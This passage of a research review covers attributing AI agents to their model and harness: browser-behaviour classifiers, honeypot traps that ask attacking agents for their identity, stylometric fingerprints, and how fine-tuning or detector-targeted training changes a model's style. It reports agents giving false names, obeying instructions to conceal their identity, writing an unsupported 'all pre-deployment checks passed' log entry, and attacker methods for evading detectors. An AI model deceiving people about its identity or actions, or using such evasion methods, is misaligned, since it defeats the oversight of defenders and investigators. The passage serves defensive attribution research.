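Typing was especially useful for identifying agents. ChatGPT Agent pasted its text with Ctrl+V, even when its browser identified the computer as a Mac, where the usual shortcut is Cmd+V. Skyvern inserted most of a long passage at once and then typed the last 20 characters about 10 milliseconds apart. People typed much more slowly and less regularly, and often pressed a key before releasing the previous one.

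Several of these signs come from the harness. For example, the researchers found both the 20-character rule and the 10-millisecond delay in Skyvern's source code. Both would remain if the model were replaced, but anyone running Skyvern could change them by editing the code. The near-perfect scores therefore apply to these agents as they normally run, and are weak evidence of how easily agents could be identified if their operators tried to make them look human.

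The study is also too small to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that combined browser properties with behaviour made no mistakes in the test. But the test used a fifth of all sessions, so it included only about 109 of the 546 human ones. Even if those sessions were independent, the true false-positive rate could be up to about 2.7%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if agents made 1% of visits, only about 27% of alarms would be correct, even if the classifier caught every agent.

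Kang and colleagues also reported perfect accuracy from behaviour on the page, in a test with six agents and 30 people. They compared this with the timing of page requests and with technical details of the network connection. Request timing correctly classified 85.7% of sessions as a particular agent or as a person, but its F1 for people was only 54%.

Network details seemed to identify people much better, with an F1 of at least 95%. But to protect their privacy, participants used the researchers' laptop, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise that computer. This is less of a concern for the behavioural results, which depend on things like mouse movements and key presses.

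Some of the differences came from how the agents organised their work. In all 30 of their runs, Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the task on the last page. Kang and colleagues attribute this to these agents being designed to list the pages before starting, whereas AutoGen and Browser Use decide what to do one step at a time. Kang and colleagues also argue that imitating human behaviour would take an agent a fair amount of effort, and that altering its encrypted connections would take even more, but they didn't test either form of evasion.

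### Recognisable without a chat habit

Assistant habits such as narration, numbered structure and politeness play little part in these results. The identifying features include pauses, malformed tool inputs, the order of steps in an attack and the settings of a typing function. In the browser experiments of Lugoloobi and colleagues, the classifier couldn't have detected assistant habits directly, because its 41 measurements didn't include anything the agent wrote.

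Wordiness could still have affected the measurements indirectly, because the classifier counted key presses, and a model that types a complete, polite question into a search box presses more keys than one that types two keywords. But people also write long queries, and an agent that pastes its text may press hardly any keys. Researchers would need to compare the queries themselves to find out whether wordiness matters.

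Chat training may also make models follow instructions, though this isn't one of the three assistant habits. For the forum task in *FP-Agent*, the researchers told the agents to type their text rather than paste it. Only Claude changed its method, and it then typed with less than a millisecond between keys. Claude may have followed the instruction because of post-training, but its impossible typing speed, which would let a website detect it, more likely comes from the software that carries out its actions.

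Erdem's models differed in which service they attacked first, but chat training is only one possible reason for this difference in procedure. Like Oderinwale's comparison of coding agents, these experiments lack a base model to compare against. The developers of UI-TARS-1.5-7B made it by fine-tuning a more general Qwen model to use screens. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test that Qwen model, so it isn't clear whether the fine-tuning made UI-TARS so easy to identify.

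Instructions that suppress assistant habits would therefore leave most of these signs in place. An agent told to write tersely and never mention its developer would still have the same tokeniser, and Skyvern would still type at 10-millisecond intervals. The honeypot experiments in *Say Shibboleth* examine whether agents can hide their identity in what they write.

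## The Shibboleth honeypots: agents told to hide which model they are

*Say Shibboleth*, published in November 2026, is the closest test so far of whether a model's writing reveals its identity even when it has been told to hide it. Its authors include people who worked on LLMmap and on Palisade Research's 2024 honeypot. They attacked their own decoy servers with agents, so they knew which model was behind every attack. Investigators of real attacks seldom know this, but in one recent case the attacker's agent revealed the model by mistake.

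### When the logs name the model

In July 2026, Unit 42, the threat-research team of Palo Alto Networks, described a campaign by a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran a DeepSeek model in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness. The attacker sent the agent orders through Telegram. In response to one order, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home directory, which exposed configuration files, access keys and session logs. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that the team could read the attacker's instructions to the models.

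Records like these are much stronger evidence than any tell. The configuration files named the service that supplied the model, and the logs showed the model choosing its targets. The logs also contained plenty of narration, such as the model's explanation that it was giving up on one product because too few vulnerable copies were online. The owners of the targeted servers could not have read any of this, and would have seen short web requests that checked which version of a program was running.

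Even these records are incomplete. Unit 42 doesn't say which version of DeepSeek the attacker used. The attacker had also set up four other Chinese models. Unit 42 couldn't confirm whether OpenAI's Codex had taken part, because the attacker had configured it to limit the storage of its responses. The attacker had switched off a header that identifies Claude Code, so at least one attacker already removes the most obvious identifying signs.

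### A decoy that asks for paperwork

The defender in *Say Shibboleth* has no such logs. They see the requests that reach the decoy and the commands run on it, but not the agent's messages or reasoning, and they can't question the model directly the way Pasquini and colleagues did with LLMmap. But they can design the decoy, so the researchers placed something valuable, such as a set of access keys, behind steps that required the agent to supply information. They call these *shibboleth traps*, after the biblical story in which people gave themselves away by how they pronounced one word.

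A step is useful if different agents complete it differently. If $g(A_c)$ is the distribution of what an agent with configuration $c$ (its model and harness) enters at step $g$, the step's discriminative power is

$$\delta(g) = \mathbb{E}_{c \neq c'}\left[\mathrm{TV}\big(g(A_c),\, g(A_{c'})\big)\right]$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two configurations give the same answers equally often and 1 when their answers never overlap. Loading a web page reveals almost nothing, while filling in a free-text form can reveal a lot.

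The researchers could not calculate $\delta$ exactly, so they had Claude Opus 5 design traps, ran simulated attacks on them, and asked another agent to judge how well it could tell the attackers apart. They then revised the traps and tried again. The simulated attackers came from the same 15 models as in the final evaluation, so the results may be slightly better than for unfamiliar models.

| Trap | What the agent wants | What the agent must supply |
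|---|---|---|
| MCP server | Access keys and database credentials | Its model's name, then a log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback note |
| A2A change desk | Access keys or control of a gateway | The names of its model and harness, then two plans, a notice and a message to an engineer |
| SSH server | Keys, credentials and operating instructions | The names of its model and harness, but no prose |
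| Fleet controller | Software packages for a group of machines | Nothing, because the trap observes how the harness behaves |

MCP is a standard for connecting agents to tools, A2A is a standard for connecting them to other agents, and SSH is a common way to log in to a remote computer. In an early version of the MCP trap, Kimi K3 wrote a log entry containing "All pre-deployment checks passed", but the decoy recorded no such checks. Like JADEPUFFER's comment about a backup, the sentence is evidence that a model wrote the text, but not of what the agent did.

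*Say Shibboleth* compares the MCP trap with planted instructions, which the 2024 honeypot relied on. Five models attacked the trap in 15 runs and gave their true names in 14. In 30 runs against similar servers with planted text asking for the same information, they never gave their true names. The agents still sent 27 messages to the address in the planted text, and these would have revealed that a language model was reading it. But every agent recognised the text as a manipulation attempt, and many concluded that the server was a honeypot.

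### The names agents gave

Even when nobody had told them to, agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, usually the name of a retired model. On the MCP trap, 13 of the 15 models claimed at least once to be an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one run, Grok 4.6 made 123 connection attempts under 69 different names or spellings, and gave its true name only once.

The researchers dealt with this by listing common placeholders and borrowed names. Their rule ignores these and takes the first valid name that remains. This was correct in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name. The rule needs no examples of a model's behaviour, so it can identify a model the defender has never encountered. Its weakness is that an attacker can tell the agent to lie.

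### From prose to a model

The second method examines the agent's prose rather than the name. A program first collects what the agent wrote freely during an attack, including free-text fields and any run of four or more ordinary words. It leaves out identifiers and any text whose wording the trap prescribed.

The program then divides each text into *character n-grams*, which are overlapping sequences of two to five characters within a word. The word "rollback" contains "ro", "rol", "roll" and "rollb", for example, and similar sequences starting at each later letter. Each sequence receives a weight called *tf-idf*, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In its usual form, the weight of sequence $t$ in text $x$ is

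$$w(t,x) = \mathrm{tf}(t,x)\,\log\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(t)}$$

where $\mathrm{tf}(t,x)$ is how often the sequence occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of texts in the collection and $\mathrm{df}(t)$ is the number that contain it. A sequence that appears in every text therefore counts for little, while one that appears often in a few texts counts for a lot.

The weights turn each text $x_i$ into a long list of numbers, $\phi(x_i)$. Averaging these lists over the $n$ texts in an attack gives the trace's fingerprint:

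$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i)$$

For each known model $m$, the defender stores a template $T_m$, the average fingerprint of several earlier attacks by that model. The program subtracts $\mu$, the average of all the stored fingerprints, to remove what the models have in common. It then chooses the model whose template is closest by cosine similarity:

$$\hat{m} = \arg\max_m \frac{(f-\mu)\cdot(T_m-\mu)}{\lVert f-\mu\rVert\,\lVert T_m-\mu\rVert}$$

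The score is highest when the new fingerprint and the template differ from the average in the same direction. To add a new model, the defender runs a few attacks with it and stores the average of their fingerprints, without retraining. More complex methods, such as comparing the meanings of whole sentences, did no better and did worse on new models.

Because the sequences stay within words, this classifier can detect favourite words, word endings and some punctuation, but not the order of sentences or the layout of a page. It could detect a numbered list only through marks such as "1.". *Say Shibboleth* doesn't report which sequences mattered most, so its results can't show whether narration, numbering or politeness helped the classifier. The study also included no base models, so it can't test whether chat training causes the differences.

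### Results for 15 models

The agents ran mainly in three harnesses: Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode. For each pairing of model and harness, the researchers ran six attacks, each with one of seven tasks, such as collecting passwords or gaining access quietly. They tested the classifier under familiar conditions, then on a task or harness they had left out of its training data. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

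| Trap and evidence | Familiar conditions | Unseen task | Unseen harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, declared name | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| MCP, prose | 45% | 36% | 41% |
| MCP, both | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| A2A, declared name | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A2A, prose | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| A2A, both | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| SSH, declared name | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Most of the combined method's accuracy comes from the names. It uses the prose only when the agent gives no valid name, so the prose adds just two or three percentage points. Identifying the model from prose alone is far more accurate than guessing, but it is still wrong about half the time under familiar conditions. The prose is more useful for making a shortlist, since the right model was among the top three candidates in 67% of runs on the MCP trap and 78% on the A2A trap.

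Across the two traps that collected prose, the classifier identified Grok 4.6 in 81% of runs but GLM-5.3 in only 21%. Its accuracy on the MCP trap fell by nine percentage points when the task was new to it, so part of what it had learned was probably specific to the tasks.

White and colleagues reached 98% with similar character-level features, but their test was easier in several ways. They had about 240,000 conversations and six candidate models instead of 15. Their agents also chatted about many topics, while every agent in the decoys was asked for the same few kinds of workplace record. Any of these differences could help explain the gap.

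The decoys had no human visitors and no ordinary attack scripts, so all these figures measure attribution, not detection.

### Identifying the harness

The fleet trap identifies an agent's harness without using the agent's prose. It contains a log with three leaked credentials, and harnesses differ in which ones they mask before the model reads the log. Hermes Agent shortens two of them, while OpenCode and Claude Code leave all three intact. When the agent tries to use a credential, the defender can see whether a harness has altered it. The trap also delays one response for 150 seconds to see when the harness gives up, and checks whether requests arrive together or one at a time. These probes identified the right harness in 92% of runs across four harnesses. Fewer than half of the runs contained conclusive evidence, and the researchers decided most of the others from weaker signs that the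 model could also have produced, for instance by setting its own time limit. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so its result can't fully separate the harness from the model. An operator could also change many of these signs by editing the harness.

### Telling agents to lie

To test concealment, the researchers gave six models a system prompt that told them to keep their identity secret and give a particular false name when asked. The three false names all belonged to real models outside the 15. Five of the six models ran in Hermes Agent, and Claude Opus 5 ran in Claude Code. All six attacked the A2A trap, and their task was to gain access. The researchers also ran the same models without the instruction.

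| Evidence used | No instruction | Told to give a false name |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 95% | 8% |
| Prose | 81% | 77% |
| Both, original rule | 100% | 8% |
| Both, revised rule | 100% | 79% |

The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs and their own name in the other 8%. The original combined method always used a valid name over the prose, so it counted nearly all the false names as correct. Accuracy from prose fell by only four percentage points, and the test, with six models and one trap, is too small to show whether even that drop was real.

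The 81% figure is surprisingly high, given that the classifier identified only 54% of runs from prose on the same trap in the main test. The choice of models doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the classifier identified these six from their prose 53% of the time on average in the main test, close to the average for all 15. More likely, accuracy was higher because the concealment test used a single task and mostly one harness, and the classifier already had examples of every model, task and harness involved. The small difference between 81% and 77% is therefore more informative than either number, and a defender facing an unfamiliar attack should expect lower accuracy.

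Under the revised rule, the defender accepts a declared name only if they have a template for that model, and otherwise relies on the prose. The 79% follows from the other results. The defender still correctly identifies the 8% of agents that told the truth, and identifies 77% of the remaining 92% from their prose, which adds about 71 percentage points.

This works only because all the false names came from outside the 15 models. If the agents had claimed to be Grok 4.6, the revised rule would have accepted the false name, and accuracy would have fallen back to about 8%. A defender could ignore names completely, but that would reduce accuracy on honest agents from 100% to 81%. It might be better to check whether an agent's prose resembles that of the model it claims to be, but the researchers didn't test this.

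The revised rule also gives up the main advantage of asking for a name, which is that it can identify models outside the known set. In a small trial on the open internet, one of the traps recorded an attack by an agent it identified as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which the researchers had tested. The revised rule would have rejected that name and chosen the closest of the 15 known models, which would have been wrong if the agent was telling the truth. That is hard to know without logs like those Unit 42 found.

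### What a more careful attacker could change

The system prompts instructed the agents to lie about their names but didn't ask them to write differently, and no one fine-tuned the models to disguise their style. The test therefore shows that a model's prose remains recognisable when the model gives a false name, but not whether the prose would remain recognisable after a deliberate attempt to change it.

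An attacker could ask for a different style, give the agent ready-made text, or have another model rewrite everything before the agent sends it. Kimi K3 did something close to using ready-made text without being asked. To get the keys for another site on the MCP decoy, it resubmitted its earlier records, changing only the site's name. A human operator could write one set of records for an agent to reuse this way, and the decoy would then collect the operator's style.

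When White and colleagues matched conversations from the same agent, removing punctuation, a simple disguise, lowered the AUC by less than 0.03. Having another model reword the text lowered it much more. The researchers suggest that their system relied more on content than on style. The Shibboleth classifier depends on exact sequences of characters, so rewording would probably hurt it more than it hurt theirs.

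The prose result differs from that of *AgentTrace*, in which a writing-style classifier did badly when models claimed to be GPT-4o. It recognised GPT-4o itself in 94% of trials, but each of the other models in only 12% to 24%. The results may differ because the *AgentTrace* agents copied fixed strings into a tool, which gave them little opportunity to show their own style, while the Shibboleth agents had to compose several passages. A false name doesn't seem to disguise a model's style in that much writing, but a short tool argument may contain no recognisable style.

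This is also the main obstacle to using the method outside a honeypot. An ordinary server doesn't prompt an intruder for a risk assessment, and the web requests in the Unit 42 case contained almost no prose. On the SSH trap, the classifier would have had no usable evidence if an agent lied about its name. The trap did record the agent's shell commands, but Shibboleth didn't analyse them. Another study, Trace, has used shell commands to identify model families.

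### A test with no prose

A defender may be able to identify an agent's model without needing prose from it, by asking multiple-choice questions. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) describes a system that presents these questions as a CAPTCHA, the kind of test that websites use to block bots. The questions have no right answer. When asked 20 times to choose an African animal from a list, GPT-5.6 Luna always chose the giraffe and Kimi K2.6 always chose the lion. The system records how often each known model picks each option, then finds the model most likely to have given the agent's answers.

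With ten questions, it identified 25 models with an average accuracy of 99.0%. Yan and colleagues also tested seven of the models in four working harnesses, where accuracy averaged 94.1% after ten answers and 99.7% after 30. These preferences are not assistant habits, and Yan and colleagues don't trace them to any stage of training.

Instructions unrelated to hiding an agent's identity can still change its answers. After ten answers, the system correctly identified Claude Sonnet 5 every time in Hermes Agent but only 67.1% of the time in OpenClaw, where accuracy rose to 96.5% after 30 answers. Yan and colleagues think the lower accuracy may be due to OpenClaw's security notice, which tells the model not to trust outside content.

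An instruction to choose at random might do much more damage. Yan and colleagues recognise that agents could give misleading answers, and suggest mixing in real CAPTCHAs to catch unreliable ones, but they didn't test this defence. An agent that could tell which puzzles were real could solve those correctly and randomise only its preferences. Fine-tuning could also change the preferences. Yan and colleagues say that a fine-tuned version might then count as a different model, in which case the defender would need to collect a new fingerprint.

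## What fine-tuning for other purposes leaves of a model's style

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike the instructions in the Shibboleth experiments, and anyone who downloads an open model can do it. Someone might fine-tune a model to teach it a new task, to remove its refusals, or to remove the tell itself. Removing the tell, which includes training against a detector, is a deliberate attempt to change how the model writes. In the other two cases, any change of style is a side effect.

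An investigator would want to know whether the fine-tuned model keeps its assistant habits, and whether its text still resembles the original model's closely enough to identify the original. A model could stop writing numbered lists but still favour the same words, or the reverse.

### Why a style might survive or vanish

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

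where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the example response. The loss falls when the model gives the example responses a higher probability. If all the examples are answers to maths problems, nothing in the loss directly penalises a polite email or a heavily commented script, so those habits might survive.

Many people also fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which restricts the size of the change. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction, $\Delta W = BA$, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 correction has 131,072 adjustable numbers, under 1% of the 16.8 million in the original.

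However, the correction applies to every token the model writes, whatever the subject. Every example has a style as well as a topic. Maths solutions that begin with the first calculation teach a model to skip the greeting, and it may then skip greetings elsewhere. Since a few stylistic tokens can make a base model write like a chat model, a small change in how replies begin could also make a chat model write much less like one.

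### A little maths training

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) measured this side effect in prose. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA on two collections of maths problems. Each run made one pass through 1,200 examples from a single collection. The original and fine-tuned models then answered the same 799 general prompts, and a classifier predicted which of the two had written each reply.

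The researchers also varied the strength of the correction after training, using weights $W_\alpha = W_0 + \alpha\,\Delta W$ with seven values of $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 1. The fine-tuned models became easier to tell from their originals as $\alpha$ rose. The table gives the average over all seven strengths and both collections, and includes some other pairs of models for comparison. All figures come from classifiers that used words and character sequences.

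| Models to tell apart | Accuracy (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and its maths-tuned versions | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | 59.0% |
| Qwen3 8B and its maths-tuned versions | 70.5% |
| Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B, distilled from it | 71.2% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B, distilled from it | 99.1% |

The maths training changed Llama's general writing about as much as switching to the 70-billion-parameter version would. It changed Qwen's more, and the maths-tuned Qwen models were easier to tell from the original than the next larger Qwen model was. The averages understate the effect of normal fine-tuning because they include strengths as low as 0.05, at which the correction has hardly any influence.

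Even so, a classifier that is right about 60% of the time is detecting only a small difference in any one reply, so much of the original style presumably survived. The difference could still become obvious over many replies. If the classifier's errors were independent, a majority vote over 100 replies would be right about 97% of the time.

We should expect any training to change a model's text somewhat. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) could tell models apart by their text even when the models had learned from exactly the same data, and found that a different random seed can be enough. So a detectable difference between a fine-tuned model and its parent doesn't mean that the parent's style is gone.

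The Minitron results suggest that related models do not always write alike. *Distillation* trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, but the classifier almost never confused the Mistral model with its distilled version. However, distillation is a much heavier intervention than fine-tuning on 1,200 maths problems.

### Examples with a style of their own

Fine-tuning has a much larger effect when the training examples are the kind of writing the observer later sees. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues described earlier, two base models became much harder to tell apart after training on the same ChatGPT conversations. The researchers could also distinguish the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B 96.8% of the time. Their classifier was stronger than the one in the maths experiment and learned from more text, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But conversations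 plausibly change conversational style more than maths problems do.

The amount of training should matter too, but the text experiments above don't isolate it, because varying $\alpha$ changes the strength of a finished correction, not the length of training. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026), a study of image generators, did vary the length. It fine-tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion, each on photographs and, separately, on illustrations from the Naruto series. In all four runs, the model was further from its original after 4,000 training steps than after 250. For one model trained on the illustrations, the distance rose from 0.70 to 1.45. The original was still the nearest match. Language models may behave similarly, but results from image generators are weak evidence for that.

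Changing a model's style does not necessarily make it harder to detect. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg et al., 2024) compared how often chat models, base models and people used each part of speech. The chat models' usage was slightly closer to people's than the base models' was, but the chat models were easier to detect. A fine-tuned model could likewise lose a familiar habit and gain an equally noticeable one.

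Fine-tuning can also leave evidence of what the model learned. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports an attempt to guess the subject area of fine-tuned models' training data from the text they produced. The guesses were right for 63.9% of 36 models, and for 61.1% when they used only the average meaning of the text, so most of the signal was in what the models wrote about rather than how they wrote. The 63.9% estimate is rough because there were so few models, and its wider confidence interval runs from about 42% to 86%.

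### Does further training bring back the base model?

The maths experiment suggests that most of a chat model's style survives a little unrelated training, but there is a theoretical reason to expect the opposite. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are *elastic*, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. If this applied to style, even training unrelated to style could weaken assistant habits.

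Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing data, because a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. Under their assumptions, when a small new dataset disturbs the model, the change in its fit to each older dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$ follows

$$|\mathcal{D}_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\mathcal{D}_i}\big) \approx \text{constant}$$

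Here $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of the dataset, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's output distribution is from the dataset's. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the chat data, the model would move about 1,000 times further from the chat data than from the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more.

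The derivation assumes that the model learns from all the datasets together. In practice, developers train on them in sequence, and the most recent data may have more influence than its size suggests. The researchers also acknowledge that they had to assume a particular statistical distribution for the data.

They tested the idea in two ways. In one experiment, they saved a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in every comparison, across three models and three datasets, though some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so the earlier versions' answers may simply have been easier to learn.

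In the other experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. Models with more of the desired training scored better at first, but their scores fell faster. The decline then slowed, which they interpret as the models approaching their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

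This is good evidence that a few hundred or a few thousand examples can undo much longer training. It is weaker evidence about side effects, because the new examples directly opposed the old ones. Training on maths problems doesn't penalise narration the way training on negative reviews penalises cheerfulness. The levelling-off could also mean that the model had learned most of what it could from the negative examples, whether or not the result resembled its pretrained behaviour.

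*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the elasticity account, offers one way to reconcile this theory with the maths results. It links the reversion mainly to examples that differ greatly from what the model would have written. Even many examples in the model's usual style should then do little damage to its habits, while terse or oddly formatted ones could do more.

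A return to pretraining wouldn't necessarily end narration, either, since a base model can also pick it up from tutorials.

### Recognising the parent

Modarres and colleagues didn't test whether a classifier could identify a fine-tuned model's parent among unrelated models. That test would be closer to an investigator's problem, since an attacker may have downloaded a fine-tuned model that nobody has profiled.

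Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, ran such a line-up with hundreds of publicly available fine-tuned models. They gave the unknown model $g$ and each candidate parent $f$ the same $T$ short, random prompts, and counted how often both chose the same next token:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\big]$$

The candidate with the highest $\mu$ is the most likely parent, provided its lead over every other model is too large to be chance. With 3,000 prompts, the true parent came first for 93% of the derived models in a set with ten pretrained models, and for 89% in a set of smaller models with 57 pretrained models. Most ordinary fine-tuning therefore leaves a lot of the parent's behaviour in place. The researchers expected heavy fine-tuning to cause more misses, but they don't break these results down by the amount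 of training.

In the set of smaller models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of true parents the test found from 56% to 77%, but lowered its precision from 95% to 92%. With more data, the test began to detect weaker similarities between models that were not parent and child.

Similarities in ordinary prose can also mislead about whether one model was fine-tuned from another. When Sun and colleagues left Grok-2 out of a classifier's training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's replies to ChatGPT. This doesn't show that Grok-2 is a fine-tuned version of ChatGPT, because the classifier could only choose among the models it was trained to recognize, and the resemblance could come from the two models having similar training data.

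The random-prompt test also requires access to the model and examines single tokens, so an investigator couldn't apply it to a log. They couldn't apply the method in *RAFP* (2025) to a log either, because it requires giving the model specially optimised prompts. With those prompts, it identified a version of Llama 2 7B every time after three successive rounds of fine-tuning on different tasks.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi and Huang, 2025) describes a test that can work from text alone. Models are more likely to memorise data from late in their training, so a developer who knows the order of the training data can check whether a suspicious text reflects that order. One version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens of text. Another needs only a few hundred, but the developer has to repeat the end of the training run, perhaps the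 last 1%, with the data in a different order.

This test could help the developer of an open model show that someone is using a derivative of it. Someone investigating an intrusion would need the developer's help to use the test, unless the model's training records were fully public. The test also isn't based on assistant habits, so a match wouldn't show that any of them had survived.

### Removing refusals

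Training that removes refusals would remove at least one clue to a model's identity, the wording of its refusals, which LLMmap relied on. It might also make apologies and warnings rarer.

Narration and numbered steps don't depend on refusing, so there is less reason to expect them to disappear. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), standard safety training has much of its effect in the first few tokens of a reply. Undoing it might leave most of the later text unchanged, but this depends on the method of safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens.

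The style of the training examples matters too. Long, orderly answers from another chat model could reinforce the habit of numbering steps, while short, blunt ones could weaken it. None of the works discussed here compared a model's narration or formatting before and after its refusals were removed.

### From fine-tuned prose to fine-tuned commands

None of these studies fine-tuned an agent and then measured narration or structure in its commands. The closest case is the Qwen model trained on Claude's coding runs, but that comparison didn't cover commentary.

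*The Assistant Axis* provides indirect evidence about agents. It measured how strongly three chat models' internal activity resembled their default assistant character during simulated conversations. The models stayed within the assistant's usual range when helping with code, but drifted away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. The user's latest message was a good predictor of how closely the model would resemble the assistant in its next response. Requests for bounded tasks and technical explanations, the kind of work most agents spend their time on, kept the model close to the assistant.

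The same paper concludes that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the assistant character. Its evidence comes from changing prompts and internal activity, with no further fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much training would be needed to detach a model from that character. A model can also stay in character without writing comments in its code.

Commands leave less room than prose for a surviving style to show. On a new set of prompts, Modarres and colleagues' classifier identified which of eight models had written a piece of advice 95.3% of the time. When the models rewrote a supplied passage, a task that fixes most of the content, its accuracy was 35.9%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A shell command is probably even more constrained than a rewrite.

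The likely effect on an agent's style depends on what the new training covers. Fine-tuning on maths or medical questions would probably leave the comments in its scripts mostly unchanged. But training on thousands of recorded shell sessions that contain only commands would penalise every unnecessary comment, and could remove the agent's habit of writing them even if the trainer only wanted a more capable agent.

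A fairly simple test would be to fine-tune separate copies of one chat model on maths problems, verbose agent runs and terse agent runs, saving each copy after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Each saved copy would then do the same tasks in the same harness. Counting comments, printed status lines and numbered steps would show how quickly each habit fades. Running the matching base model on the same tasks would show whether the fine-tuned agents were reverting to its style or copying their new examples.

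## Fine-tuning aimed at AI-text detectors

Training a model on maths problems can change its style by accident, but an adversary can also change it deliberately by training the model to fool an AI-text detector. Researchers have done this repeatedly with prose and a few times with code, though nobody appears to have done it with an agent's commands. The prose and code results are the best available guide to how well a telltale habit survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

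Current commercial detectors do well when nobody is trying to fool them. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on 5,000 human-written abstracts, and Pangram flagged one. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), a newer version of Pangram flagged no human documents and caught 96.7% of fully AI-written ones.

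### Training a model against a detector

In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B using detectors' own scores as the training signal. The AUC (also called AUROC) of one detector, OpenAI's RoBERTa-large classifier, fell from 0.84 to 0.63. The training did little damage to the model, whose perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) rose only from 8.7 to 9.0. When the researchers accepted more damage, the AUC fell to 0.30.

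An AUC of 0.30 means that when the detector compared a human text with a machine text, it rated the human one as more machine-like about 70% of the time. If the two had been indistinguishable, the AUC would have been 0.5. The model had overshot human writing, so anyone who knew about the attack could have reversed the detector's scores and picked out the machine text about 70% of the time.

Training against one detector often weakened others, but not always. The model trained against RoBERTa-large also lowered the AUC of Originality.ai, a commercial detector, from 0.99 to 0.69, but GPTZero's AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Another model, trained against Winston AI, lowered that detector's AUC to 0.20 but left RoBERTa-large's almost unchanged at 0.83, apparently because it had learned quirks specific to Winston AI.

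Most of these experiments started from the base version of Llama 2, so they don't show assistant habits disappearing. A separate test on essays used the chat version, and after training, RoBERTa-large had an AUC of only 0.26 on that model's essays.

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 detectors, all set to the same false-positive rate, on a collection of over six million machine-written texts. The adversary altered the text in 11 ways after it was generated, without changing the model. These alterations easily fooled the detectors, as did text from unfamiliar models.

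Later fine-tuning experiments found that how much detection performance drops depends on the kind of text. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) trained versions of Llama and Gemma to write more like people. On average, detectors lost about 5 percentage points on scientific abstracts, but 35 points on Llama's news articles.

### Learning to write like one author

One of the largest drops in detection comes from a copyright study that was not designed to evade detectors. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and three chatbots to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of these authors, one author at a time.

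| Who wrote the passage | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Trained human writers | 0% | 0% |
| Chatbots with instructions and examples | 97% | 91% |
| ChatGPT fine-tuned on the author | 3% | 0% |

Readers with postgraduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages to those of the prompted chatbots, but preferred the fine-tuned model's passages to the human ones. Before fine-tuning, these readers tended to dislike the passages that Pangram scored as most machine-like, and features such as clichés explained part of that link. After fine-tuning, those features explained almost none of it. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the training removed the machine-like features instead of hiding them.

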